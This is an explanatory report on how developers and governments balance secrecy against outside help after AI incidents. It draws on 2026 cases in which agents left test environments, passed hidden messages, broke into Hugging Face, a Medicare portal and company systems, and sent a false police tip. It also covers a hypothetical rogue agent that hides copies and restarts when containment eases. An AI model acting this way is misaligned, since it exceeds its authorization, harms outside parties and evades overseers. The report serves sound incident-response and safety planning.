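# Secrecy and outside expertise in the response to a serious AI incident

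## What a serious AI incident is, and why its responders must choose between secrecy and help

A serious AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour causes, or could soon cause, major harm or a loss of human control over the system. The company or laboratory that trained the system (its developer) and the public authorities must then decide whom to tell, how much to tell them and how soon. This decision was a matter for planning until the summer of 2026, when several incidents required developers and authorities to make it.

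In an invented case, a developer is testing an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can run commands and use the internet with little supervision. Its task is to find bugs in a practice copy of some software. One evening an engineer notices that the agent has been using a password nobody gave it, on a server that belongs to another company. By midnight twenty employees know. The security staff can see which machines the agent reached but cannot explain why it went there. The researchers who trained the model recognise its tendency to look for shortcuts, but they have never seen this attack technique. Nobody knows whether copies of the agent are running elsewhere, or whether the other company has noticed. Two people at an outside laboratory have studied this kind of behaviour for a year. Calling them would probably help, but it would also mean sharing a working attack, and the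 news that the developer has lost track of its own system, with two more people.

### Incidents, control incidents and near-misses

Since October 2026, the US government's term for what the agent did has been "control incident". The definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), ten voluntary practices from the national standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA). ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI.) In a control incident, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any hostile party directed the agent to act. The limits can be implicit, so the agent's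 actions count even though nobody at the developer had written down "do not log in to other companies' servers". An event can also count if it affects nobody outside the developer.

The agencies separately define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the password in the invented case had not worked, the event would have been a near-miss, but the developer's controls would still have had the same gap.

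Control incidents and serious incidents overlap, but neither category contains the other. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, discusses an Anthropic model that was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real one and filed 20 incomplete applications. This looks like a control incident, as Hoefer points out, but the State Department processed none of the applications and the harm was slight. Conversely, if an attacker planted text that hijacked an agent (a prompt injection) and the agent then disabled a hospital's network, the incident would certainly be serious, but it would not be primarily a control incident because the agencies would treat the agent's actions as instructed.

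A control incident also differs from a cybersecurity incident, because the AI system is the source of the incident rather than a computer system or its data being the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server, but an agent can also make an unauthorised payment, move a machine or write to strangers without breaching any computer's security. *AI Incident Management*, a NIST presentation from May (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), drew a similar line between AI as the object of an incident and AI as its subject. Its working definition of an incident with AI as the subject required harm. The October definition does not, so it covers many events that a developer could once have kept to itself as oddities of testing.

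The victim of an ordinary cyberattack holds much of the evidence and has a large say in who hears about the attack. In a control incident, the organisation whose system caused the incident holds the most important evidence, and it often has the most to lose by sharing it.

### Who knows what

The developer has the model, the records of what the agent did and some understanding of how training shaped it. The victim knows which parts of its network the agent touched and which passwords it took. A cloud provider that rents computers to either or both of them can see unusual traffic and switch machines off. If the agent exploited a flaw in someone else's software, the maker of that software is usually best placed to repair it for every customer. Outside safety researchers may have seen similar behaviour in models from several developers. Intelligence agencies may know whether a foreign government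 is watching the event or has already stolen the model, things a company is unlikely to discover by itself.

Ordinary obstacles keep these pieces apart. Contracts and privacy law restrict what a cloud provider may inspect or pass on. Competing developers guard their training methods from one another. Agencies cannot show secret intelligence to people the government has not vetted. Even inside one company, the skills are spread across different teams. OpenAI concluded in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that recognising and responding to such behaviour can take specialists in alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its makers intend), safety, security and the later stages of training. OpenAI wrote that report after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, in July 2026. Hugging Face announced on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure*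 (2026), that an autonomous AI agent system was behind the intrusion. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that the agents might be its own.

Not all developers expect outsiders to take part in the response. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, separates three activities in its slides for a NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Information sharing is a continuous exchange among industry, researchers and government. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after the event. Incident response is containing the event and recovering from it in real time, and the Forum lists only internal teams and affected parties as key actors in it. Taken literally, this scheme means that the two outside researchers in the invented case would hear from the developer before or after the emergency,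 but not during it.

### The vocabulary of secrecy

Most of the rules for handling such knowledge come from governments and computer-security teams. Under the *need-to-know* rule, a person receives a secret only if their task requires it, however senior they are. A *compartment* is a closed group inside a secret programme whose information other members of the programme may not see, so that one careless or disloyal member can give away only a part. A *security clearance* is a government's formal finding that a person may receive classified information. To enter a compartment, someone with a clearance must also be *read in*, or admitted to the group that knows.

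An *embargo* is an agreement to keep information within a named group until a set date or event. It usually rests on a promise or a contract, whereas classification rests on law. Software security has a similar custom called *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder of a flaw first tells those who can fix it, then publishes once a fix exists or a deadline passes. The name of the flawed software came out this way after the Hugging Face intrusion. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that by 28 July readers could find both the name and release notes listing eight separate vulnerabilities. The *Traffic Light Protocol* (TLP) is a set of colour labels that show how widely a recipient may share a document. The October guidance is labelled TLP:CLEAR, so anyone may pass it on.

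### Two ways to fail

Responders can fail by letting information out. A leak may spread details that other people can copy, such as a working attack or a way around a model's safeguards. It may also alert an adversary. The adversary is usually a criminal group or a foreign government, which could exploit a flaw before anyone repairs it, but in some AI incidents it could be the AI system itself. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a hypothetical rogue agent that hides copies of itself across consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors news articles and communications. When the news suggests that the authorities are relaxing their containment measures, the program restarts the agent. If the system under investigation can read press releases or messages on the company's chat service, it may learn about the response from them.

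The other failure is poor coordination, in which the people able to help are absent, late or working from different facts. This can happen even when nobody chooses secrecy. OpenAI, for example, missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the July intrusion, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). But secrecy makes the failure more likely. A need-to-know rule works when somebody can say in advance which task requires which fact, and in the invented case nobody can, because nobody understands what the agent is doing. A manager who admits only people with an obvious role will leave out the specialist whose role becomes obvious on the third day. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues more broadly in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that developing human-level AI in secret would worsen the risk of losing control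 of it.

Leaks are easier to see than failures to ask for help. A leak has a date and often a culprit, but the record doesn't show which researchers could have helped and were never called. A manager who fears blame may therefore guard against leaks more heavily than the danger warrants. Caution is still reasonable, because a developer can bring in more people later but can't take back information it has already shared.

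Hoefer observes that incident reports become more sensitive as they become more useful. A frank account of what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew helps anyone trying to prevent a repeat, but it is just as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor. A company may keep such an account secret because it fears a lawsuit or because it fears a copied attack, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which.

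### Two frameworks for the emergency

Researchers have only recently begun to plan for the most serious of these incidents. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. They divide the problem into detection, escalation and containment, and find gaps in each. Detection depends on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited checks by independent evaluators. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Developers have no common approach to escalation and no clear threshold at which an incident becomes an emergency. Firewalls and malware detection may not contain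 a capable system, especially one that has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices.

Part of this has changed since July 2025. The October 2026 guidance includes a definition and recommends that developers set severity scores, although NIST, NSA and CISA still list those scores among the areas for future work. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, has proposed a scale in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. At Level 5, the highest, control mechanisms have broken down and corrective measures do not work. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the institute placed three of the summer's incidents at Level 2, which covers isolated or sporadic events. A shared scale would matter for secrecy because it would let a developer and a government agree beforehand on the level at which to contact each outside party.

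Somani and colleagues want developers to write and rehearse escalation protocols, and governments to consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise an alarm. Outside researchers and government AI safety institutes would help build the evidence that a system is safe. The institutes would also help developers and government departments coordinate across sectors and borders. Two of the recommendations conflict in an emergency. Governments should improve information sharing among everyone concerned, but they should also tighten the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and algorithmic techniques, which an outside expert may need to examine.

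Gruetzemacher uses a narrower definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which nobody controls the AI systems any longer and regaining control would be either extremely costly or impossible. For cases where it would be impossible, he proposes only prevention, by hardening infrastructure. For cases where it would be extremely costly, he sorts containment measures into three classes. The last column of the table below follows from the measures he describes.

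| Class | Containment measures | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Isolating or shutting down a system, up to a single data centre | The developer |
| 1 | Shutting down computing clusters or cloud regions, cutting networks, disabling robots | Cloud and network operators, national authorities, other governments |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production over wide areas | The highest political leaders, probably in several countries |

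Before anyone orders a given class of containment, the damage from the incident should be roughly as great as the damage the containment would cause. Class 2 measures would probably harm billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water, so Gruetzemacher reserves them for an imminent loss of human power and requires extremely confident verification first. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025, *Infinite Potential*) ran four sessions of a RAND exercise with a comparably drastic premise. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a cabinet-level body. People at that level cannot verify a model's behaviour themselves, so they need someone in the room or on a secure line who can.

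His framework also separates adversarial incidents, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control, from accidental ones, in which, for example, many agents interact too fast for people to follow. For accidents he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that engineers install beforehand, like those that halt stock trading in a crash. For adversarial incidents he recommends deliberate steps, each authorised at a higher level than the last, which officials keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. The distinction also affects how secretive responders need to be, though he does not pursue this. In an accidental incident no AI system is trying to read their messages, so they can speak more freely. In an adversarial one they may have to keep their plans off any network the system could reach. But it is hard to tell the two apart, and Gruetzemacher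 leaves detection and verification outside his framework. A developer may therefore need outside safety researchers most when it does not yet know how careful it must be in talking to them.

Gruetzemacher argues that, without significant new regulation, developers are the only parties likely to stop an adversarial incident before it outgrows Class 0. He lists the lack of any discussion of international coordination among his paper's main limitations. He is probably right that developers can stop a system first, but they may still need outside help to understand what happened. OpenAI halted its agents in July by shutting down its own workloads, a measure well within Class 0, and it still turned to the security firm CrowdStrike, to the maker of the flawed software, and to two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent review of how its models had behaved.

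## Learn from the 2026 incidents: who knew what, and when

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each discovered in 2026 that their models had done things to outsiders that nobody had asked for. For four of these cases, company statements, press reports and papers tabled in the Australian parliament give most of the dates when the model acted, when the developer noticed, and when the victim, a government and the public found out. In three of the cases, months passed before the public knew. Secrecy accounts for some of that delay, but more of it passed because nobody had noticed the incident. In Australia's case, a further month passed while OpenAI finished its investigation.

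### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The warning signs go back to May, according to OpenAI's technical report. Agents in training had begun to leave one another messages in an internal store of software packages, which OpenAI had never meant them to use for communication. By 26 May, some of them had also reached the internet without permission. An internal team observed both behaviours around that time.

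Staff saw the messages again a month later. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the research network, and responders found agents in a cybersecurity evaluation using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. Late on 4 July the agents' activity knocked the store offline. Responders investigated the next day, found that agents had gained administrator control of the store, and shut it down. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and within about a day agents were back on the internet.

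The leaders responsible for the 5 July response did not know that the message board existed, although an internal team had seen it in May and responders had seen it in June. OpenAI has not explained why the news did not reach them. Nothing in its account suggests that anyone hid it, though the effect was much the same. The leaders saw the problem as a server that agents had taken over, and rebuilding it with tighter access was a sensible repair for that problem. But the research agents that set up a new message board on 8 July had been trained while they had access to the old one. A researcher who knew this might have warned that rebuilding the server would not end the behaviour. We can only guess whether the leaders would then have kept the evaluations switched off. OpenAI says only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

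Hugging Face announced its intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later, still unaware that it was connected to Hugging Face.

They made the link on 20 July. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had evidence that the other needed. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

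OpenAI did so before it had finished containing the problem. Staff reported that the model family's workloads had been shut down by 23 July, stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and found and shut down one more version on 29 July. OpenAI's account of the response names Hugging Face, JFrog and several outside advisers, but no government agency. Fortune (2026) noted in September that no US law required OpenAI to tell one.

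The company is now writing rules on which model behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must join the response, and who may decide to pause an activity or notify an affected party. Such rules would have helped in May only if the team that saw the messages had recognised that they needed escalating. This is hard to recognise because agents in training constantly do odd things, most of which have no consequences.

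### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. (It was already 19 June in Australia, so published dates differ.) Much of what followed is known from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out as a timeline.

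Nobody noticed the Medicare breach for eight weeks. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs, and by 12 August its security team had documented the breach. On 10 September, at 2.42 am Australian time, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The email described a "security vulnerability", reported no sign that the model had reached patient-level records, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. OpenAI sent it to an address that the agency keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public.

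Services Australia's staff found the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily sweep of that inbox. They began checking the claim after the weekend, on Monday 14 September, and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. The same day, the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence service, according to Guardian reporting collected in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear until nine days after the email. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, although the offer of a briefing had been in its inbox for twelve days.

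Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September. OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before it reported to the agencies in full, and admitted that it should have shared its early findings without waiting. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, where the company admitted that it had botched the matter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

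The apology seems to have repaired some of the damage. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reported that Albanese told reporters OpenAI had been constructive and open since the breach became public. But the incident led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

OpenAI had better ways to reach the government. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and later said that Altman had not mentioned the breach. Altman may not have known about it. If so, information was not passed on within the company, as had happened during the July response about two months earlier.

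### Gemini and three companies

In May, Google's Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies during a hacking exercise run by Irregular, an outside testing firm. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes an Irregular spokesperson as saying that the firm notified all the relevant developers in late July. Google confirmed the events on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that her team had contacted the affected companies, but the statement Sabin quotes does not include a date for that contact.

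The Irish Times reported in *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) that Google had judged that the breaches did not require public disclosure. Google had some grounds for this, since the model stopped once it identified the companies as real, and Irregular says it fixed all known problems on its side weeks before the news came out. If Google told the three companies promptly, the people who most urgently needed the information had it.

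Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had also broken into outside systems because of the same problem in Irregular's tests, and the four companies disclosed this separately over seven weeks, with Google last. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that the public therefore heard of a series of separate breakouts. Four developers independently losing control of their models would be alarming news about what models can do, whereas a badly configured test environment at one supplier calls for better checks on suppliers. The press had traced the first three cases to Irregular by August, so Google's silence did not completely hide the common cause, but it did hide how far the problem extended.

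### Anthropic's police tip and visa applications

On 18 July, during an automated test on randomly chosen web pages, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented eyewitness tip about a real unsolved homicide. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company published a report on 9 October, and the police issued a statement the same day. The tip had been caught as spam, so the police had never passed it on for investigation.

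The police called the delay in both detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) makes clear. Some coverage did not separate the two. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), for example, says the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident. Anthropic was unaware of the incident for 72 of the 83 days between the tip and the report, then took at most 11 days to tell the police and the public. Critics can fairly say that Anthropic was not watching its tests, but not that it withheld the news for two months.

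The same report covered the 20 applications on the US visa website. A model filed one in May and the other nineteen in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). If someone at Anthropic or the State Department had spotted the May application, Anthropic could have changed the test before August. Since publishing the report, Anthropic has kept live internet access off for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

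### The dates side by side

In the Medicare, police and visa cases, the victim was a public body, so one message could notify both the victim and the government. "Undated" in the table means that neither the companies' statements nor the press coverage described above gives a date.

| Case | Model acted | Developer noticed | Victim heard from developer | Government heard | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
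| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Alert 19 July, link made 20 July | 20 July | No notice recorded | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | Email 10 September, read 11 September | Same email; prime minister's office nine days after it | 23 September, from the prime minister |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Late July, from Irregular | Undated | No notice recorded | 18 September, after a press report |
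| Police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | By 9 October | By 9 October (the police) | 9 October |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August | Undated | Undated | Undated (the State Department) | 9 October |

### Time lost because nobody noticed

Two cases have a full set of dates and a long delay, and in both, most of the delay came before the developer knew anything. OpenAI was unaware of the Medicare breach for 55 of the 84 days before its email, and Anthropic was unaware of the police tip for 72 of 83 days. Google learned of Gemini's breaches about two months after they happened. It is unclear how long Irregular had known by then.

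Emergency help from outside would not have shortened these delays, because developers cannot call in experts about an event they have not noticed. Standing arrangements that gave outside reviewers regular access to test logs might have helped. The reviewers could have looked for the kinds of behaviour that OpenAI and Anthropic later found by searching their own records. But they would have needed a great deal of access, and OpenAI had billions of runs to search, so the developer's own automated monitoring would still have had to do most of the searching.

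The victims were another possible source of warning. Hugging Face detected its intruder without help and said so publicly within days. Services Australia had the agent's traffic on its server, and the police had the tip in their system, but to them these looked like ordinary traffic and ordinary spam. If developers marked their test traffic with a company name and phone number, a website owner who noticed something odd would know whom to call. The mark would not stop a model that was trying to hide, but in the police and visa cases the model was filling in forms, apparently without trying to hide, and a mark could well have led to a call within days.

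The warnings inside OpenAI are a separate case, because people had noticed them but the information went no further. Outside help was hardly needed here. Before restarting the evaluations on 7 July, the leaders could have asked the training teams whether anyone had seen agents behave like this before. An outside specialist might have prompted them to ask, but a checklist could have done so too.

Between 17 and 20 July, however, an outsider, Hugging Face, had the information OpenAI lacked. Its investigators had at some point found the name of an OpenAI server. If they had it by 17 July, when OpenAI wrote to them as a customer, a direct exchange of technical evidence could have established the link three days earlier, before the agents gained control of more of OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July. Neither company had an obvious reason to start such an exchange. OpenAI thought it might be a victim,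 and Hugging Face may have been wary of showing its evidence to a customer whose server appeared in it.

### Time lost to finishing the investigation

OpenAI knew of the Medicare breach for 29 days before it wrote to Services Australia, and said it was waiting until it could give a complete report. Waiting has a purpose, because first accounts are often wrong, and an agency told only that a model may have entered one of its systems can waste days looking in the wrong place. A mistaken warning to a foreign government would also be embarrassing and would make the next warning less credible.

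The argument is weak in this case because Services Australia owned the server and so could do part of the investigation better than OpenAI could. Its staff started on the Monday and confirmed the flaw in about two days, strengthening the system's security as they went. If OpenAI had sent a short warning on 12 August and the agency had moved as fast as it did in September, it would have confirmed the flaw by about 17 August. Instead, the flaw stayed open for the rest of August to anyone else who found it, while the one company that knew about it prepared a fuller account. Of the delays in the four cases, this is the one that outside help could most clearly have shortened.

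OpenAI's own conduct in July supports the same conclusion. It told JFrog about the flaw in JFrog's software within a day of finding the break-in, and it told the public about the attack on Hugging Face while it was still shutting models down. In both cases it spoke before it had all the facts. These disclosures were easier to make than one to Services Australia would have been. Software makers have established procedures for receiving reports of flaws, and reporting a flaw doesn't involve admitting to wrongdoing. Hugging Face had already announced that an AI agent had attacked it, so OpenAI would have found it hard to stay silent. Telling Services Australia would have meant confessing to a break-in that the agency had not noticed, with no established procedure to follow.

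The last part of the Australian delay was the nine days the email took to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office. OpenAI had reported its own break-in through the channel a hobbyist would use to report a website bug, and the agency at first handled it as a bug report. Neither secrecy nor thoroughness explains most of this delay. A phone call to the Australian Signals Directorate on 10 September might have saved most of the nine days.

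### Time lost to secrecy

Google's seven-week delay is the clearest case of a developer that knew and chose not to tell the public. Outside experts would not have shortened the delay, since Google already knew about the breaches. A reporting duty could have, and so could an agreement among Irregular's four customers to announce the problem together. In the end, a newspaper made it public. Google reportedly said that the breaches did not require disclosure. Neither that reason nor OpenAI's explanation to Australia rests on a fear that somebody would copy the attack, which is the best argument for secrecy in an incident of this kind.

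OpenAI's silence towards Congress is harder to classify. After the Hugging Face incident, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to ask whether the company knew of similar cases. Fortune reported on 7 September that, according to Ryan, OpenAI had refused to answer. The company's security team had known about the Medicare portal breach since 12 August. If OpenAI refused after that date, it was keeping a known breach from lawmakers who had asked about such cases. If it refused earlier, it may have had little to tell them yet.

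Governments also keep such incidents quiet for a time. The tabled messages show Australian staffers worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to. The prime minister spoke four days after his office heard, a short delay, and at least part of the government's preparation was securing the portal.

To an outsider, a company that is hiding an incident looks the same as one that is still investigating it, and the company itself may not clearly distinguish the two. A better guide to its intentions is whether it tells the victim early about anything the victim can act on, even if it withholds the rest. OpenAI failed to do this for Services Australia, though it may not have meant to hide anything. Google may have done it for the three companies that Gemini entered. If its staff contacted them in late July, its public silence left the public less informed but did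 the victims very little harm. If they waited until September, the victims spent those weeks unaware that a model had been inside their systems.

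## Decide what must stay secret, from whom and for how long

The short warning that OpenAI could have sent Services Australia in August needed to include only the name of the server and how the agent got in. OpenAI could have withheld the full transcript, its training methods and its unfinished theory of why the agent did it. Each part of an incident file needs its own decision about secrecy, because different people could misuse different parts and some parts stay dangerous much longer than others. Responders who treat the whole incident as one secret can't send a warning like that.

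### How true information does harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when people spread, or might spread, true information that causes harm or helps someone cause it. Some of its categories describe the form the information takes. A *data hazard* is specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus or, in an AI incident, working attack code. An *idea hazard* doesn't need such detail, because a capable person who learns that something is possible can often work out the rest. An *attention hazard* can arise even from public facts, because an adversary has many avenues to search and pointing out a promising one saves time.

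Other categories describe who gains or suffers. An *enemy hazard* strengthens someone who wishes us harm, and a *competitiveness hazard* strengthens a rival. An *embarrassment hazard* may cause distress or damage a reputation. Bostrom also includes the *information system hazard*, in which an input makes a computer system misbehave. Agent transcripts can pose this hazard because they may contain text that would hijack another model when responders ask that model for a summary.

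Bostrom catalogued these harms without weighing them against the benefits of openness, so a fact may fit one of his categories and still be worth disclosing. He also warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may conclude that the secret is valuable. When partial information creates the danger, he thought the best response might be to release more information.

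### Sort the file by who could misuse it

The table applies these ideas to eight parts of an incident file. The entries are starting points for responders to adjust to the incident.

| Part of the file | Who could do harm with it | When secrecy loses its point |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Criminals, foreign states, rival developers | When anyone can download an equally capable model |
| Usable attack details | Criminals, foreign states, other copies of the agent | When most users have installed a fix |
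| Dangerous capabilities | Criminals, foreign states | When defenders have prepared, or someone else has shown the same capability |
| Agent transcripts | Depends on the passage | Depends on the passage |
| Personal data | Fraudsters, blackmailers | Never for the public, but the people concerned can know at once |
| Trade secrets | Rival developers | When rivals have the method or it is obsolete |
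| Facts that create legal liability | Litigants, though the harm falls on the company | As soon as a victim or an authority needs the fact to protect people |
| The bare fact that something happened | The AI system, if it is still at large; criminals looking for the same flaw | When containment is secure, or outsiders have noticed |

Attack details should stay secret even after a patch is released, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw in machines that nobody has updated. In *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018), prepared for the US Senate, Manion wrote that coordinated disclosure ends only when users have widely installed the fix. He was then a technical manager at CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps companies coordinate such repairs. Other details need to stay secret for much less time. In the invented case, the password that the agent used is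 harmless as soon as the other company changes it, perhaps an hour after the developer calls, but the technique that found the password may work on thousands of other servers, so it should stay secret for longer.

Capabilities are harder to handle because defenders and attackers want the same facts. A hospital's security staff and a criminal gang would both like to know that a model can now break into a common type of server without help. Leaving out the method doesn't fully solve this, because just knowing that the attack is possible can help an attacker (an idea hazard). Responders may have to accept some of that risk when defenders need time to prepare.

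A transcript mixes all the other parts, so responders should divide it. The commands an agent ran on a victim's server should go to the victim, and outside safety researchers need the reasoning that led to them. The record of which actions set off the developer's monitors should be limited to very few people for as long as those monitors are in use. If it became public, it could end up in the training data of later models.

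A developer can also limit what recipients do with its trade secrets. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes. Such limits make it easier to show a rival something sensitive, but an engineer who has read about a useful training method can't forget it when they return to ordinary work.

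Announcing only that an incident has happened usually does little harm. The exception is an adversarial incident like Gruetzemacher's example, in which the AI system follows the news, so even a vague announcement could do harm.

### Tell public protection from reputation

Bostrom's list of information hazards includes embarrassment, so a company can honestly call an embarrassing fact an information hazard. Responders therefore need a stricter test. For each fact they withhold, they should write down who would misuse it, what that person would do, and which event would end the danger. They should also ask whether they would still withhold the fact if it made the company look good.

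A working attack passes the test for secrecy, because it's just as dangerous when it reflects well on the people who found it. The fact that OpenAI didn't notice the Medicare breach for eight weeks would fail, because a company that had caught its agent within an hour would probably have said so in the press release. Google's reported reason for staying silent about Gemini fails at the first step, because it doesn't identify anyone who could have misused the news.

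Outsiders can later ask for the written entry and check whether the company released the information when the stated event occurred. If the entry dates from after the first press enquiry, they have reason to doubt it. Bostrom noted that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He quoted an essay by Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets gives insiders status and power, and so influences their judgement of what publication would endanger.

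The test is too strict in at least one case. Bostrom cited a study that found evidence that publishing detailed transcripts of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate meetings discouraged dissent and seemed to make the debate worse. Incident responders may likewise stop sharing their first guesses if they expect them to be published, even though the response depends on those guesses. It makes sense to keep their discussions private until the incident is over, provided that the people who need the underlying facts still get them.

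### Label each part

Once responders have chosen an audience, they need to tell recipients who else may see the information. The *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a standard maintained by FIRST, an international forum of incident-response teams, has four labels for this. RED information is for the individual recipients only, so someone who hears it in a meeting may not repeat it to a colleague who was absent. Recipients may share AMBER information within their organisation and with its clients, but only with people who need to know. A variant, AMBER+STRICT, excludes the clients. Recipients may share GREEN information within their community but not on public channels, and they may share CLEAR information with anyone.

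The developer in the invented case might label its file like this on the first morning:

| Item | Label and recipient | Condition to add |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | None; they stay on the developer's machines | Outside researchers test the model there |
| Server, time and password used | AMBER+STRICT, the other company | May go to its security contractor |
| Working attack technique | AMBER+STRICT, the maker of the flawed software | Review when most users have the fix |
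| Warning that agents can do this unaided | GREEN, security and AI safety teams | Name the teams; leave out the method |
| Transcript extracts showing the agent's reasoning | RED, the two outside researchers | Remove passwords and names first |
| Customer records the agent opened | AMBER+STRICT, the other company | It may tell the customers concerned |
| Relevant training methods | RED, the two outside researchers | Use only for this investigation |
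| Who saw an early alert and did nothing | AMBER+STRICT, the developer's staff | Pass on at once anything a victim can act on |
| Statement that an agent left its test | CLEAR | Release once the other company has secured its server |

The software maker gets the report under AMBER+STRICT because its engineers have to discuss the flaw with one another to repair it. Under RED, the one person who received the report could not show it to the rest of the team.

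Several of the added conditions come from rules that a newcomer could easily miss. Under CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022), a company that receives AMBER information may not pass it to its own outside security firm without the sender's permission. But a government cybersecurity agency may count constituents, regional governments and national security partners among its clients, so an AMBER report to an agency can spread further than the sender expects. If a GREEN document doesn't specify its community, readers should assume the community is cybersecurity defenders, which would leave out many AI safety researchers. On a call, anything a speaker doesn't label counts as CLEAR, which is a dangerous default when people are tired and may forget to label what they say.

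TLP relies on trust between the people who share information. It has no legal force and doesn't override disclosure laws. It also has no rules on encryption or storage, so an agent with access to the company's chat server can still read a RED document stored there. The labels have no expiry date unless the sender adds one. FIRST lists risk to an organisation's reputation among the grounds for using RED or AMBER, so a label doesn't show whether the secrecy would pass the test above.

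### The Spectre and Meltdown embargo

People have practised this kind of sorting longest in coordinated disclosure. Manion considers the problem largely solved when one researcher reports to one vendor, and a recent case fits his view. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that no production system relied on. Anthropic had shown the attack to HAWK's designers in June and agreed the release with them, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum. The designers had weeks to check the mathematics, and they withdrew the scheme 17 hours after publication.

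Disclosure is much harder when many companies are involved, as it was in 2017 with Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors. The flaws let a program read memory it should not have access to, which might hold passwords or encryption keys. SecurityWeek reported that Google's Project Zero, whose researchers found the flaws, set the embargo after consulting the affected companies. The team usually allows 90 days for a repair, but gave the companies about six months because the flaws were so complex.

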